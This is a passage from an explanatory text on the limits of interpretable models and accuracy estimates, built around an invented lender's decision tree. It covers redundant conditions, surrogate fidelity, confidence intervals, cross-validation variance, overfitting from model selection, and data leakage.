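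The lists also show the applicant what would change the prediction. With a clean record or more time in his job, he would have reached a leaf that predicts repayment. A different level of debt would not have helped him.

The path for borrowers with a missed payment, low debt and an older job leads to a prediction of repayment. The low debt rules out one of the two leaves that predict default, and the older job rules out the other, so the missed payment is redundant. An officer who read this path as a list of reasons would cite the missed payment as a reason to expect repayment. Two of the tree's four paths therefore contain a redundant condition, and 30 of the 200 test loans follow those paths.

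Better design cannot always prevent this. Suppose a clinic wants to flag any patient who has at least one of n warning signs. Whichever sign the tree tests first, a yes flags the patient, and a no leaves the same problem with n − 1 signs. The path that ends with a yes on the last sign therefore includes n − 1 earlier answers of no, although the yes alone would be enough. With ten signs, the ten paths that lead to a flag contain 55 conditions in total, although one condition per path would do. The order of the tests doesn't matter, so even the smallest tree that gets every case right contains redundant conditions. Izza and colleagues use this example to prove that a path can be any number of times longer than the explanation it contains.

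The researchers also measured how common redundancy is in trees that a program learned from public data. The program's makers advertise it as interpretable, and the researchers limited its trees to a depth of six. Of the 30 trees they describe individually, 27 had at least one redundant path. The share of redundant paths ranged from zero to 86%, with a median of about a third. In a tree for lending data, 73% of the 23 paths were redundant, and on average a quarter of the conditions on those paths were unnecessary.

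Trees that other researchers had optimised to be both small and accurate did no better. Between 55% and 75% of their paths contained unnecessary conditions, and on one path three of the five conditions were unnecessary. Most of the example trees that Izza and colleagues collected from textbooks and surveys, including some from the early days of tree learning, also had such paths.

Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, concludes that it is a myth that decision trees are naturally interpretable. He explicitly bases this on a narrow definition, which equates interpretability with short explanations from which nothing can be removed. A loan officer looking for a strange rule in the tree doesn't need the shortest explanation of each prediction. A path with a redundant condition is still true, because every borrower with a missed payment, low debt and a new job does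 receive a prediction of default.

Software can also remove the redundant conditions quickly, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the tree. In the experiments, cleaning up a tree took 0.06 seconds on average, compared with 70 seconds to train it. (Finding the shortest possible explanation, rather than one from which no more conditions can be removed, is NP-hard.) The officer then needs a program to find the reasons for a prediction, which takes away some of the appeal of a model she can read unaided. But the shortened explanation is exactly right about the tree, unlike the approximate explanations of black boxes that Rudin criticises.

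Redundant conditions do the most harm when people act on each condition in a path separately. Izza and colleagues worry that an unnecessary condition might distract a doctor from the symptoms that matter. If a lender tells an applicant that it refused him because of a missed payment, low debt and a new job, he might spend weeks proving that it recorded his debt wrongly, even though correcting the record would not change the prediction.

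### Small changes in the data

A loan officer can read the tree to see how the lender's model works. But a slightly different set of training loans could have produced a different tree, so she may be learning less than she thinks about what distinguishes borrowers who default.

Suppose the lender's records also show who exceeded an overdraft limit in the last year. In this invented example, 200 of the 800 training borrowers exceeded a limit, 200 missed a payment, and 180 did both. Of the 200 who missed a payment, 104 defaulted, and of the 200 who exceeded a limit, 103 defaulted. Splitting on missed payments leaves an average impurity of 0.2517 and splitting on overdrafts leaves 0.2539, so the tree splits on missed payments first.

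Now suppose that two of the defaulters who had missed a payment but had no overdraft problem had repaid their loans instead. The two impurities become 0.2519 and 0.2498, and the question about overdrafts moves to the top of the tree. Changing the outcomes of two loans out of 800 has changed the first question an officer reads. The rest of the tree may change too, because the program now chooses each later question for a different group of borrowers. The new tree would probably be about as accurate as the old one, but an officer reading it would conclude that overdrafts matter most, rather than missed payments.

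The program that builds the tree keeps only the question with the best score, so when two questions have almost the same score, a tiny change in the data can replace one with the other. Bastani and colleagues describe this as the main difficulty in proving that a program will find the right tree.

Bastani and colleagues solve this by using more data at every step. They can do this because their tree imitates a black box, which can label as many artificial patients as they like. Their program first estimates how the characteristics of real patients are distributed. Wherever it considers a split, it generates 1,000 artificial patients who satisfy all the conditions on the path so far, gets the black box's prediction for each, and picks the best question for that group. It therefore doesn't run short of cases as it moves down the tree, as an ordinary program does. Bastani and colleagues prove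 that, under mild conditions, as the number of artificial patients at each split grows, the result converges to the tree a greedy program would build with unlimited data.

The lender cannot do this with real loans, because it can't invent borrowers and find out whether they repay. Even unlimited data would not solve the whole problem for a reader. When two questions are almost equally useful, one still has to go first, and the finished tree does not show how close the other came to being chosen.

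The lender can at least check how much its tree depends on the particular loans in the sample. Cross-validation already grows ten trees, each on a slightly different set of loans. Analysts usually look only at these trees' errors, but they could also compare the questions used to split the loans. If the top question was about missed payments in all ten trees, the officer would have some reason to regard that split as a real feature of the lender's borrowers. If the top question differed between trees, she should treat the final tree as one of several possible summaries of the data.

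### Causes and stand-ins

Even a split that appears in every tree may not identify a cause. The program selected the question about jobs because the answers helped separate past defaulters from other borrowers. It did not test whether new jobs cause defaults. If an officer advises an applicant to wait until he has been in his job for a year, the wait will change the prediction but may not make him more likely to repay.

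Bastani and colleagues trained a random forest, a black-box model, to predict which patients would be diagnosed with diabetes, so that doctors could offer preventive help to those at risk. They then built a decision tree to imitate it and showed the tree to three doctors. For one group of patients over 50 with high cholesterol, the tree predicted a low risk if they also had a fungal nail infection, abdominal pain or blood in the urine, or took a certain arthritis medicine, and a high risk otherwise.

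The doctors found this odd. None of these complaints is known to protect against diabetes, and nail infections are, if anything, more common in people who have it. They suggested that a patient with several recorded complaints must have been seeing a doctor, who would probably have noticed the risk of diabetes and advised the patient on how to reduce it. Patients with nothing else on record might not have seen a doctor.

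The researchers tested this idea on the records of 9,370 patients from 375 other healthcare providers. Among those over 50 with high cholesterol, diabetes was more common in patients who had not visited their provider in the past year than in those who had gone once. Beyond one visit, diabetes became more common as visits increased, as expected if sicker people go more often. This supports the doctors' explanation but doesn't prove it, because people who don't see a doctor may differ in other ways from those who go once a year.

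If the doctors are right, the nail infection stood in for medical attention, which the model's data did not record directly. A reader who read the split as a cause would conclude that nail infections prevent diabetes. Few people would believe that, but they might make the same mistake with a more plausible stand-in. As in the pneumonia case, a provider that used the model to decide whom to help might withdraw help from patients whose risk was low only because they had been receiving it.

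A list of the forest's most important inputs would not have revealed the problem. None of the complaints was among the top 40, because they lowered the predicted risk only within one group of patients. Abdominal pain, for instance, had almost no correlation with diabetes across all patients, but a correlation of about −0.1 within the group. The tree showed the pattern because each path describes a particular group. This is an advantage of reading a tree, provided that the reader investigates strange splits.

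Researchers can make this error themselves. For one question in the experiment with graduate students, the students read that smoking increases the risk of diabetes and that a hospital was starting a programme to help smokers quit. The question was which patients the hospital should target "according to the decision tree". To answer, the students had to find the group for whom the tree uses smoking status to predict risk. But the program that builds the tree includes smoking status only where it improves the predictions. Other smokers might benefit just as much from quitting, even though the tree predicts their risk without it.

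This is an example of a second common misreading, which is to assume that a variable is irrelevant if it is missing from a tree or from one of its paths. The invented overdrafts predict default almost as well as missed payments do, but they add little once the program has split on missed payments. Of the 20 borrowers who had an overdraft problem but no missed payment, seven defaulted. The tree would predict repayment for all 20 with or without a question about overdrafts, so pruning would remove the question. An officer who stopped asking applicants about overdrafts because of this tree might regret it, particularly if the lender's data on missed payments later became less reliable.

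A variable may also be missing from a tree because of how healthcare providers keep records. Bastani and colleagues built separate models for the two largest providers in their data. Impaired fasting glucose, an early sign of diabetes, was a strong predictor at the second-largest provider but not at the largest. The diagnosis was recorded for 10% of patients at the second-largest provider, compared with 1% at the largest. The researchers thought that the second-largest provider might have tested more patients for it or recorded the results more carefully. The largest provider's tree therefore doesn't show that impaired fasting glucose is harmless to its patients.

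Stand-ins matter most when a lender is not supposed to use some fact about an applicant. The lender's tree doesn't use age. But young people are more likely to have started a job recently, so among applicants with a missed payment and low debt, the tree is more likely to predict default for the young. The officer can tell from reading the tree that changing only an applicant's age would never change the prediction, but not whether the tree predicts default more often for the young than for the old. To find out, the lender has to run the tree on applicants of different ages and compare the results.

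### Reading a tree that imitates a black box

So far the officer has been reading the model that makes the predictions, except in the examples where a tree imitates another model. A tree of that kind is called a surrogate tree. It lets a company use a more accurate black box and still have a tree to read. On the diabetes data, for example, the random forest had an AUC of 0.84 and an ordinary tree only 0.70.

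How well a surrogate imitates its black box is its fidelity. The simplest measure, which Qian and colleagues use, is the share of cases in which the two give the same output. If f is the black box, g is the surrogate and x₁ to xₙ are the cases, then

F = (number of cases with g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)) / n

Unlike accuracy, fidelity does not depend on what actually happened. A surrogate that matched all of a bad model's predictions, including its mistakes, would have a fidelity of 100%. For models that predict one of two outcomes, Bastani and colleagues prefer computing the AUC with the black box's predictions in place of the real outcomes. By this measure, their tree imitated the forest better than an ordinary tree or a rule list did. Its fidelity also rose as they allowed it more leaves, so a company has to choose between a closer imitation and one that people can read easily.

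Bastani and colleagues argue that if a surrogate approximates a black box well, any serious fault in the black box should also appear in the surrogate. They conclude that an expert who reads the surrogate and approves of its reasoning can deploy the black box with some confidence. But fidelity is an average over all cases, so a surrogate with high fidelity can still miss a serious fault that affects only a few.

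Suppose the lender replaces its tree with a black box and builds a surrogate to explain it. The surrogate has the same three questions as the old tree and agrees with the black box on 196 of the 200 test loans, a fidelity of 98%. The other four loans belong to the only borrowers over 70 with a clean payment record, and the black box predicts default for all four. A fourth question, about age, would have exposed this, but the analysts had stopped at three to keep the surrogate short, and the question about jobs accounted for more loans than one about age would have. The officer reads the surrogate, finds nothing wrong and approves the black box, which then rejects every applicant over 70.

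In this example nobody meant to mislead her. But a company with something to hide could build many surrogates and show her one with high fidelity and no mention of age. She could not tell from the fidelity score how the company had chosen it.

In the diabetes study, the three doctors found a fault by reading a surrogate, and the researchers then confirmed that the strange pattern was also in the data. Surrogates are useful in this way because a suspicious rule gives people something specific to check. Finding no suspicious rules is much weaker evidence, because a fault may lie in the cases where the surrogate and the black box disagree.

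High fidelity does not guarantee similar results either. Qian and colleagues imitated programs that had learned to land a spacecraft on the moon in a game. One surrogate tree chose the same action as the original program in 78% of situations but got less than half of its score. A logistic regression agreed with the same program less often, in 73% of situations, but got almost twice its score. Fidelity gives every situation equal weight, but a wrong move just above the ground presumably does more harm than one high in the air. The researchers concluded that the score should be the main measure and fidelity a secondary one.

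Their paper also shows readers something simpler than the surrogate itself. It prints each tree only to a depth of three to keep the diagrams legible. The scores and fidelity figures come from the full trees, so they don't measure the truncated versions in the diagrams.

A lender with a good surrogate could also discard the black box and let the surrogate make the predictions. Some of the professionals Bastani and colleagues interviewed preferred this for decisions they might have to justify to legal authorities. The officer would again be reading the model that the lender uses. But the surrogate's fidelity would only roughly indicate how often it is right. When there are two possible outcomes and the two models disagree, exactly one of them is correct. If the black box is right about 90% of loans and the surrogate agrees with it on 95%, the surrogate's accuracy could be anywhere from 85%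 to 95%. To find out where in that range it falls, the lender has to test the surrogate on loans with known outcomes.

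## How accuracy is estimated from data, and how far the estimate can be off

The lender's tree was right about 87% of 200 past loans with known outcomes. The lender wants to know how often the tree will be right about new borrowers, and the 87% is only an estimate of that. Chance alone can put the estimate several points off. It can be much further off if the analysts test the tree on the loans they used to grow it, or if they test many models and report only the best result.

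### Accuracy on the training data

A tree grown until every leaf is pure classifies its own training cases perfectly, even when much of the data is noise. Andrew Moore's lecture slides on overfitting show this with 32 records, one for each combination of five yes-or-no inputs. The outcome matches the fifth input, except in a random quarter of the records, where Moore reverses the outcome. The full tree gives each record its own leaf, so it classifies all 32 correctly.

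Moore then makes a test set in the same way, reversing a newly chosen quarter of the outcomes. A quarter of the tree's leaves contain reversed outcomes from the training set. The tree is wrong when exactly one of the leaf and the test record is reversed, so its expected error is 1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. A tree that uses only the fifth input would be wrong on a quarter of the test records, and no model could have a lower expected error. It would also be wrong on a quarter of the training records, so choosing between the two trees by training accuracy would favour the worse one.

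Suppose the lender's analysts shuffled the outcomes of the 800 training loans, so that nothing about a borrower had any connection with default. The full tree would still score 100% on those loans, provided that no two borrowers had identical records and different outcomes. On new loans, with outcomes shuffled in the same way, it would predict default for about a fifth of borrowers at random and be right about 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, 12 points below the baseline.

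According to *An Analysis of Reduced Error Pruning*, this kind of noise fitting happens in the lower levels of a tree, after the program has used up the relevant attributes. A tree with three questions therefore has much less room for it than a tree with a hundred leaves.

Other models can memorise noise too. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that neural networks trained on images with random labels reached zero training error, but their test error was no better than chance. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that the same networks, when trained on the true labels, had low error on both the training and test images. Since a model with 100% training accuracy can be useless or excellent, the analysts need loans that weren't used to grow the tree.

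### An interval around 87%

Suppose the tree is right about a share p of all the borrowers the lender might meet, and the 200 test loans are independent draws from that population. Across test samples of n loans, the share it gets right, p̂, has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p near 0.87 and n = 200, this is 2.4 percentage points. The textbook 95% confidence interval, the Wald interval, replaces the unknown p in this formula with p̂ and extends 1.96 standard deviations each way from p̂. For the lender, it runs from 82.3% to 91.7%.

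The substitution causes trouble in small samples. If a model gets every test case right, the formula gives a standard deviation of zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, as Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out. ("CLT" is the central limit theorem, which justifies the textbook interval when samples are large.) Wilson's interval, from 1927, avoids the substitution. It includes every value of p for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard deviations, with the standard deviation worked out from that p. Solving for the two ends gives

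(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96. For 174 correct predictions out of 200, the range is 81.6% to 91.0%, or about 82% to 91%.

The "95%" means that if the lender drew many samples of 200 loans and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy. It does not strictly mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true accuracy, though people often read it that way. A Bayesian calculation does support that reading, but it requires an assumption about how plausible each accuracy was before the test. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, the Bayesian range for the lender's tree is also about 82% to 91%.

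Statisticians judge a method of calculating intervals by how wide the intervals are and by its coverage, the share of intervals that contain the true value. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) treats coverage as more important, because a narrow interval with poor coverage only makes people overconfident. Bowyer and colleagues measured coverage by simulating language model tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true accuracy. At 100 questions, the textbook method's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Wilson's intervals and simple Bayesian ones did well even on the smallest tests.

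Two papers from 2026 also support using Wilson's interval. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated programs that classify texts and found that the Wald interval was among the least accurate and Wilson's among the better ones. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), Wilson's interval and the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian relative, scored best on simulated right-or-wrong data. The choice hardly matters for the lender's whole test, where Wilson's interval and the textbook one differ by less than a point at each end, but it matters more for small groups of loans. Anglin also did an informal search of psychology articles that reported how well language models had classified texts, and found that fewer than half included any measure of uncertainty.

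### A looser guarantee, and the price of precision

Wilson's interval still relies on an approximation. Hoeffding's inequality, which also lies behind the earlier bound for small trees, holds exactly at any sample size and for any score between 0 and 1, however the scores are distributed. For errors in either direction, it states that

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side equal to 0.05 and solving gives ε = √(ln 40 / (2n)), which is 0.096 for 200 loans. The guarantee is therefore 87% plus or minus 9.6 points, or about 77% to 97%.

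This range extends below the 80% baseline, whereas Wilson's does not. Hoeffding's range is wide because it has to hold for the most variable scores possible, and predictions that are right 87% of the time vary much less than that. Its lower end therefore isn't evidence that the tree is no better than the baseline. The looser guarantee is useful when the analysts cannot justify anything stronger, or when they want to extend it to many models at once.

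Either way, the width shrinks only with the square root of the number of loans, so halving it takes four times as many. To get an interval of plus or minus d, the lender needs roughly

n = z²p̂(1 − p̂)/d²

By this calculation, estimating an accuracy of 87% to within one percentage point takes about 4,350 test loans, while Hoeffding's inequality would require more than 18,000. More accurate models need fewer cases. At 95% accuracy, according to *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026), 480 cases are enough for plus or minus two points and 1,840 for plus or minus one. The lender has only 1,000 loans in total, and any loan it sets aside for testing can't be used to grow the tree.

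### When the cases are not independent

All these formulas assume that the test cases are independent and come from the population in which the lender will use the tree. Old loans may not resemble future ones. Even if they do, several of the 200 test loans may have gone to the same borrower, or to workers at one factory that closed. The tree would tend to be right or wrong about those loans together, so the sample would contain less information than 200 independent loans.

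Treating data from the same person as independent can greatly understate the uncertainty in an accuracy estimate. *Performance metrics in machine learning* gives an example in which a model correctly classified 85.7% of 700 segments of data from only ten people. Treating the segments as independent gives a margin of error of about 2.6 points, but resampling whole people instead of segments gives a range from 67.7% to 91.6%. The average accuracy per person was only 69.1%, because the model did best on the people who supplied the most segments.

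A common way to allow for this is to replace n with an effective sample size. If the cases come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between the model's errors on two cases in the same group, then

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 200 test loans came from 50 borrowers with four loans each, and ρ was 0.5. The effective sample would be 80 loans, and the interval around 87% would run from roughly 78% to 93% and would now include the baseline. Anglin found that adjusting the sample size was not enough, because the formula must also account for the small number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual correction for grouped questions failed on small tests, and only a Bayesian model that represented the groups explicitly had the right coverage at every test size.

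### The uncertainty in a single leaf

An applicant reaches one leaf, so the loan officer may care more about that leaf's record than about the whole tree's. Here are Wilson's intervals for the share of borrowers who default in each leaf of the invented tree:

| Path | Prediction | Defaults in the test | 95% interval for the default rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | Repayment | 14 of 150 | 6% to 15% |
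| Missed payment, high debt | Default | 16 of 20 | 58% to 92% |
| Missed payment, low debt, new job | Default | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Missed payment, low debt, older job | Repayment | 4 of 20 | 8% to 42% |

The two predictions of default look equally certain on the tree, but the range for borrowers with low debt and a new job extends well below 50%, so the test results don't establish whether most of them default. If only 40% of such borrowers defaulted, a sample of ten would still contain six or more defaults about one time in six. The lender would then be refusing a group in which most people would have repaid.

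The officer cannot fix this by using the training loans instead. About four times as many of them probably reached the leaf, but the program chose its questions because they made the leaves look pure on those loans, so the training default rate in a leaf that predicts default is likely to be too high.

More test loans would narrow the interval, but slowly. For an interval of plus or minus ten points, about 92 test loans would have to reach this leaf. Since only one in 20 did, the test set would need more than 1,800 loans. In trees with many leaves, this shortage of test loans affects leaves throughout the tree. When a single test loan reaches a leaf and the prediction is right, the Wald formula gives 100% accuracy with no margin of error, while Wilson's interval runs from 21% to 100%.

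Each leaf's interval has a 5% chance of missing the true error rate, so the chance that at least one of the four misses is about 19%. This is a reason to be careful with the leaf that looks most surprising. An officer who sees 40% errors in one leaf and 9% in another has good reason to check applicants in the worse leaf by hand, but not to quote either figure as the true error rate.

### Comparing two models on the same loans

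Suppose a company offers the lender a black box that gets 178 of the same 200 loans right, or 89%. Its Wilson interval is 84% to 93%, which overlaps the tree's. Overlapping intervals don't settle which model is better, though, because both models faced the same loans. A borrower who loses his job without warning will probably defeat both, and such cases make both scores lower without affecting the difference between them. The analysts should look at how the two models did on each loan:

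| | Tree right | Tree wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Black box right | 168 | 10 |
| Black box wrong | 6 | 16 |

Only the 16 loans on which exactly one model was right can distinguish them. The black box won ten of these and the tree six. If the models were equally accurate, each of the 16 would be like a toss of a fair coin. The exact McNemar test calculates how often such tosses would come out at least as unevenly as ten to six, in either direction:

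p = 2 × P(10 or more heads in 16 tosses) = 2 × 14,893/65,536 ≈ 0.45

Two equally good models would show a lead this large nearly half the time, so it is weak evidence that the black box is better. It also doesn't prove that the models are equally good. An approximate interval for the black box's true lead runs from −2 to +6 points, so the black box could be slightly worse than the tree or considerably better. If the analysts had treated the two scores as coming from separate samples, the interval would have been wider, from about −4 to +8 points.

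Bowyer and colleagues also recommend using the pairing, but they found that this textbook interval performs badly on small test sets and prefer a Bayesian version. With the models disagreeing this often, the lender would need a test set of about 1,600 loans to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of two points.

The same method is a better way to test whether the tree beats the baseline. The tree is right on 22 loans that the baseline, which always predicts repayment, gets wrong, and wrong on eight that the baseline gets right. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1.6% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence that the tree is better, even though Hoeffding's range around its accuracy includes 80%.

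The evidence for the tree's third question, which asks about the job, is far weaker. Removing it changes the predictions for ten test loans, making six wrong and four right, which gives a p-value of 0.75. An officer who found the tree easier to explain with two questions could drop the third without contradicting the test results.

### Cross-validation

Setting 200 loans aside for testing makes the tree worse, because it is grown from fewer loans, and the interval for its accuracy is still wide. Cross-validation uses the data more fully. Suppose the lender had set nothing aside and its analysts had split all 1,000 loans into ten parts, or folds, of 100. They would grow ten trees, each from the 900 loans outside one fold, and use each tree to predict the outcomes in the fold left out. The estimated accuracy would be the share of the 1,000 predictions that were correct. The analysts would then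 grow the final tree from all 1,000 loans.

Each loan's prediction comes from a tree built without that loan. But the lender will use a different tree from the ten that the analysts tested. Those ten were built from fewer loans, so they are probably a little less accurate on average, and they may contain different questions. It is therefore not obvious which tree's accuracy the result describes.

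Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, distinguish the error of the model fitted to the data at hand from the average error of all the models that the same program would produce from other training sets of the same size. They write the first as Err_XY, where X stands for the inputs and Y for the outcomes, and the second as Err. A lender about to use a particular tree wants to know Err_XY, while a researcher comparing two tree-learning programs is more interested in Err.

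They proved that, for linear regression fitted by least squares with normally distributed noise, cross-validation estimates Err more precisely than it estimates Err_XY. In this setting, once the inputs are fixed, the cross-validation estimate is independent of Err_XY, the fitted model's true error. An analyst therefore can't use it to learn whether her own model is better or worse than average. For that purpose, an estimate that somebody else computed from new outcomes for the same inputs would be just as useful.

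The proof does not cover trees. In simulations with logistic regression, the estimate did follow the error of the particular model, but only weakly. As the invented overdraft example showed, trees can change a lot when the data change slightly. A lender therefore has reason to treat a cross-validation figure as an estimate for its method of growing trees rather than for the one tree its officers read. A separate test set avoids the problem, as long as the lender uses the tree it tested and doesn't grow a new one from all the loans.

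### Why cross-validation intervals are unreliable

The 1,000 cross-validation predictions are not independent, as predictions on 1,000 separate test loans would be. The same tree makes the predictions for every loan in a fold, any two of the ten trees share 800 of their 900 training loans, and each loan that tests one tree helps to train the other nine. The margin of 2.1 points, calculated at 87% accuracy as if the predictions were independent, may therefore be too small.

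Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, worked out what this does to the variance of the estimated error. Let n be the number of loans and m the number in each fold. Let σ² be the variance of the error on a single loan, ω the covariance between errors on two loans in the same fold, and γ the covariance between errors on loans in different folds. Then

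variance = (1/n)σ² + ((m − 1)/n)ω + ((n − m)/n)γ

The usual formula keeps only the σ² term and drops the covariances ω and γ, which may be tiny but have much larger weights. With 1,000 loans in ten folds, the weights are 0.001 for σ², 0.099 for ω and 0.9 for γ. If ω and γ were each a thousandth of σ², they would double the variance, and the correct interval would be about 40% wider than the one the usual formula gives.

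Bengio and Grandvalet proved that no estimate of the variance computed from the errors can be unbiased for every kind of data. The average squared error has an expected value of σ² + μ², where μ is the expected error. The average product of two different errors has an expected value of ω + μ² if they come from the same fold and γ + μ² if they come from different folds. To recover the variance, the analysts would have to combine these averages using the weights that the formula gives σ², ω and γ. Those weights add up to 1, not the 0 needed to cancel μ², so the result would be too large by μ² on average.

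Subtracting the square of the observed average error doesn't help, because the weighted sum equals that square and the result is always zero. One run of cross-validation produces only one average, so if the error is high, analysts cannot tell from that run whether the method is poor or the sample was unlucky.

In simulations, Bengio and Grandvalet found that ignoring the covariances could introduce a bias as large as the variance itself, even in large samples when the data contained outliers. They advise great caution in judging whether two cross-validation scores differ significantly.

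The theorem rules out a perfect estimate from a single run, but better approximations are possible. Bates and colleagues simulated a difficult case with 90 records and 1,000 inputs, only four of which mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. They needed to be about 1.6 times as wide to achieve the intended 10% rate.

Their remedy is to leave out one fold, run cross-validation on the rest, and compare the resulting estimate with the average error on the fold left out. They repeat this over many random divisions of the data. If Ê is the cross-validation estimate, ē the average error on the omitted fold and E the true error, then

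mean of (Ê − E)² = mean of (Ê − ē)² − mean of (ē − E)²

The analysts can observe the gap between Ê and ē. They can also estimate how far ē is likely to be from E, because the loans in the omitted fold are independent of the model. Subtracting the average squared gap between ē and E from the average squared gap between Ê and ē gives the typical squared error of cross-validation, though for a slightly smaller sample than the full one.

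In simulations with the same numbers of records and inputs, this method reduced the misses from 28% to 13%, with intervals about 1.5 times as wide as the ordinary ones. Holding out a fifth of the data gave intervals more than twice as wide. The lender has many more loans and far fewer inputs than these simulations, so its ordinary interval would probably be less misleading. In a linear regression with 20 inputs, the ordinary intervals missed too often until the sample reached about 400.

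### Choosing the best of many models

So far the analysts have tested models they chose in advance. Suppose they instead try 100 models on the 200 test loans and report the highest score. If every model is truly 85% accurate and their errors are independent, the scores will have a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The highest of 100 such scores is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, or 91%, but the model that got it would still be right only 85% of the time on new loans.

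Even with ten such models instead of 100, the best would score about 89% on average, the same as the black box offered to the lender. If the company had tried ten versions on those loans and submitted the one that scored highest, that score would be no evidence that the model was more than 85% accurate. Real models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this effect but seldom removes it.

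An ordinary confidence interval does not cover every source of error in an accuracy estimate. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a paper on diagnosing autism from brain scans, reports a Wilson interval of 86.3% to 98.3% for 57 correct predictions out of 60. It notes that the interval applies to one fixed model and does not account for how researchers selected that model or how the result might change if they trained it again.

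If the analysts list all their candidate models before looking at the test loans, they can widen the margin of error to account for the number of models. With M models, Hoeffding's margin becomes √(ln(2M/0.05) / 2n), which covers whichever model they pick. For 200 loans, the margin is 14.4 percentage points with 100 models, compared with 9.6 with one.

The correction fails when each model depends on how earlier ones scored. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, call this adaptive analysis and note that it is common in tuning models and in machine learning competitions. It can inflate the estimate more than picking the best model does. In an extreme example, 100 models predict the outcomes of the 200 test loans by tossing coins, and the best scores about 59%. The analysts then keep every model that scored above half, reverse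 the predictions of every model that scored below half, and let all 100 vote on each loan. The vote is right on about 71% of the test loans, but is still no better than a coin on new ones. It scores higher than the best single model because it uses a little information from all 100 scores.

The simplest protection is to choose between models on validation data and use the test set only once, on the finished tree. If the lender has too few loans for three separate sets, it can nest one cross-validation inside another. For each outer fold, the analysts run a complete cross-validation on the other 900 loans to choose the size of the tree, grow a tree of that size, and only then test it on the outer fold. Since the loans in the outer fold play no part in the choice, the result is a fair estimate for the whole procedure, including the choice of size. (The nested method of Bates and colleagues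 has a different purpose, which is to calculate a reliable interval.)

Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, a test set that analysts can use many times. The analysts have no direct access to it. They submit each model to a program called Thresholdout, which compares the model's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the holdout. If the two are close, the program confirms this and reveals nothing else. If they differ, it returns the holdout accuracy with random noise added. The analysts therefore learn too little about individual test cases to fit their models to those cases.

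In theory, the number of models that Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout. But its guarantee allows only a limited number of them to be overfitted, and that limit grows at most with the square of the holdout's size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), a later proposal, also emphasises this limit. Analysts who mostly submit overfitted models will use up the guarantee after far fewer checks.

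Dwork and colleagues also describe a simpler method, in which the analysts may ask only yes-or-no questions about the holdout, such as whether a model is at least 85% accurate. Ten answers have at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so they can lead to at most 1,024 final models. With M = 1,024, the formula above gives a margin of 16 points for 200 loans. This margin holds however the analysts choose their questions, but it is too wide to show that an 87% score beats the 80% baseline. With a test set this small, the lender is better off testing one finished tree once and collecting new loans before testing another.

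## Why accuracy on test data may not hold in use

Suppose the lender follows this advice. Its analysts test one finished tree once on 200 loans, find that it predicts 87% of them correctly, and report a range of 82% to 91%. The range accounts only for chance in which loans ended up in the test. Even if the calculation is correct, the tree could do much worse in use because new applicants may differ from past borrowers, or because the records may contain facts nobody knew when the borrowers applied. A person who reads the tree can sometimes find these problems, but not always.

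### Inputs that give away the outcome

Leakage occurs when analysts train or test a model on information it would not have when making a real prediction. Suppose the lender's records include the number of reminder letters it sent to each borrower. Of the 200 test borrowers, 38 of the 40 who defaulted had received more than two letters, compared with two of the 160 who repaid. A tree based only on whether a borrower had received more than two letters would be right about 196 loans, or 98%. But the lender has sent no letters to new applicants, so the tree would predict repayment for all of them and do no better than the 80% baseline.

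An officer who read this tree would see the mistake immediately if the question mentioned letters. If the question were "Is R2 above 2?", she would first have to find out what R2 meant.

The lender's original tree could contain a subtler leak. Suppose clerks update a borrower's employment record whenever they speak to him, and they speak mostly to borrowers who have fallen behind. Some of these borrowers lost their jobs after taking out the loan, stopped paying and later found other work. Their records now show new jobs, even if they had held the same job for ten years when they applied. The tree's third question would then partly detect defaults that had already happened. An officer would have no reason to object to the question, because it looks sensible and she can see which facts the tree uses but not when the clerks recorded them.

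Kapoor and Narayanan (2022), in *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, collected 20 reviews that had found errors in research using machine learning. The reviews found leakage in all 17 fields they covered, and the errors affected 329 papers. One review in radiology found problems in all 62 papers it examined. These counts come only from fields where somebody had looked for errors and found them, so they do not show how common leakage is in general.

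Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, where many researchers believed that complex models were far better than logistic regression. Every paper that claimed this failed to reproduce because of leakage. With the errors corrected, the complex models did not do substantially better than decades-old logistic regression models, so anyone who had chosen one for its accuracy would have given up readability for little gain in accuracy.

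According to Kapoor and Narayanan, readers could not have detected any of these errors from the papers alone. They propose a standard form, the model info sheet, which would have made the leakage detectable in each case. Reading a model also may not reveal a leak caused by how analysts handled the data. For instance, if some loans appear in both the training and test sets, a model can score well by memorising them, and its rules will look normal.

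### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A model can also rely on information that is available when it makes a prediction but is linked to the outcome only in the data used to build it. Computer scientists call this a shortcut. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, studied shortcuts using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained neural networks to detect pneumonia and tested each one on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied its training data and on X-rays from elsewhere.

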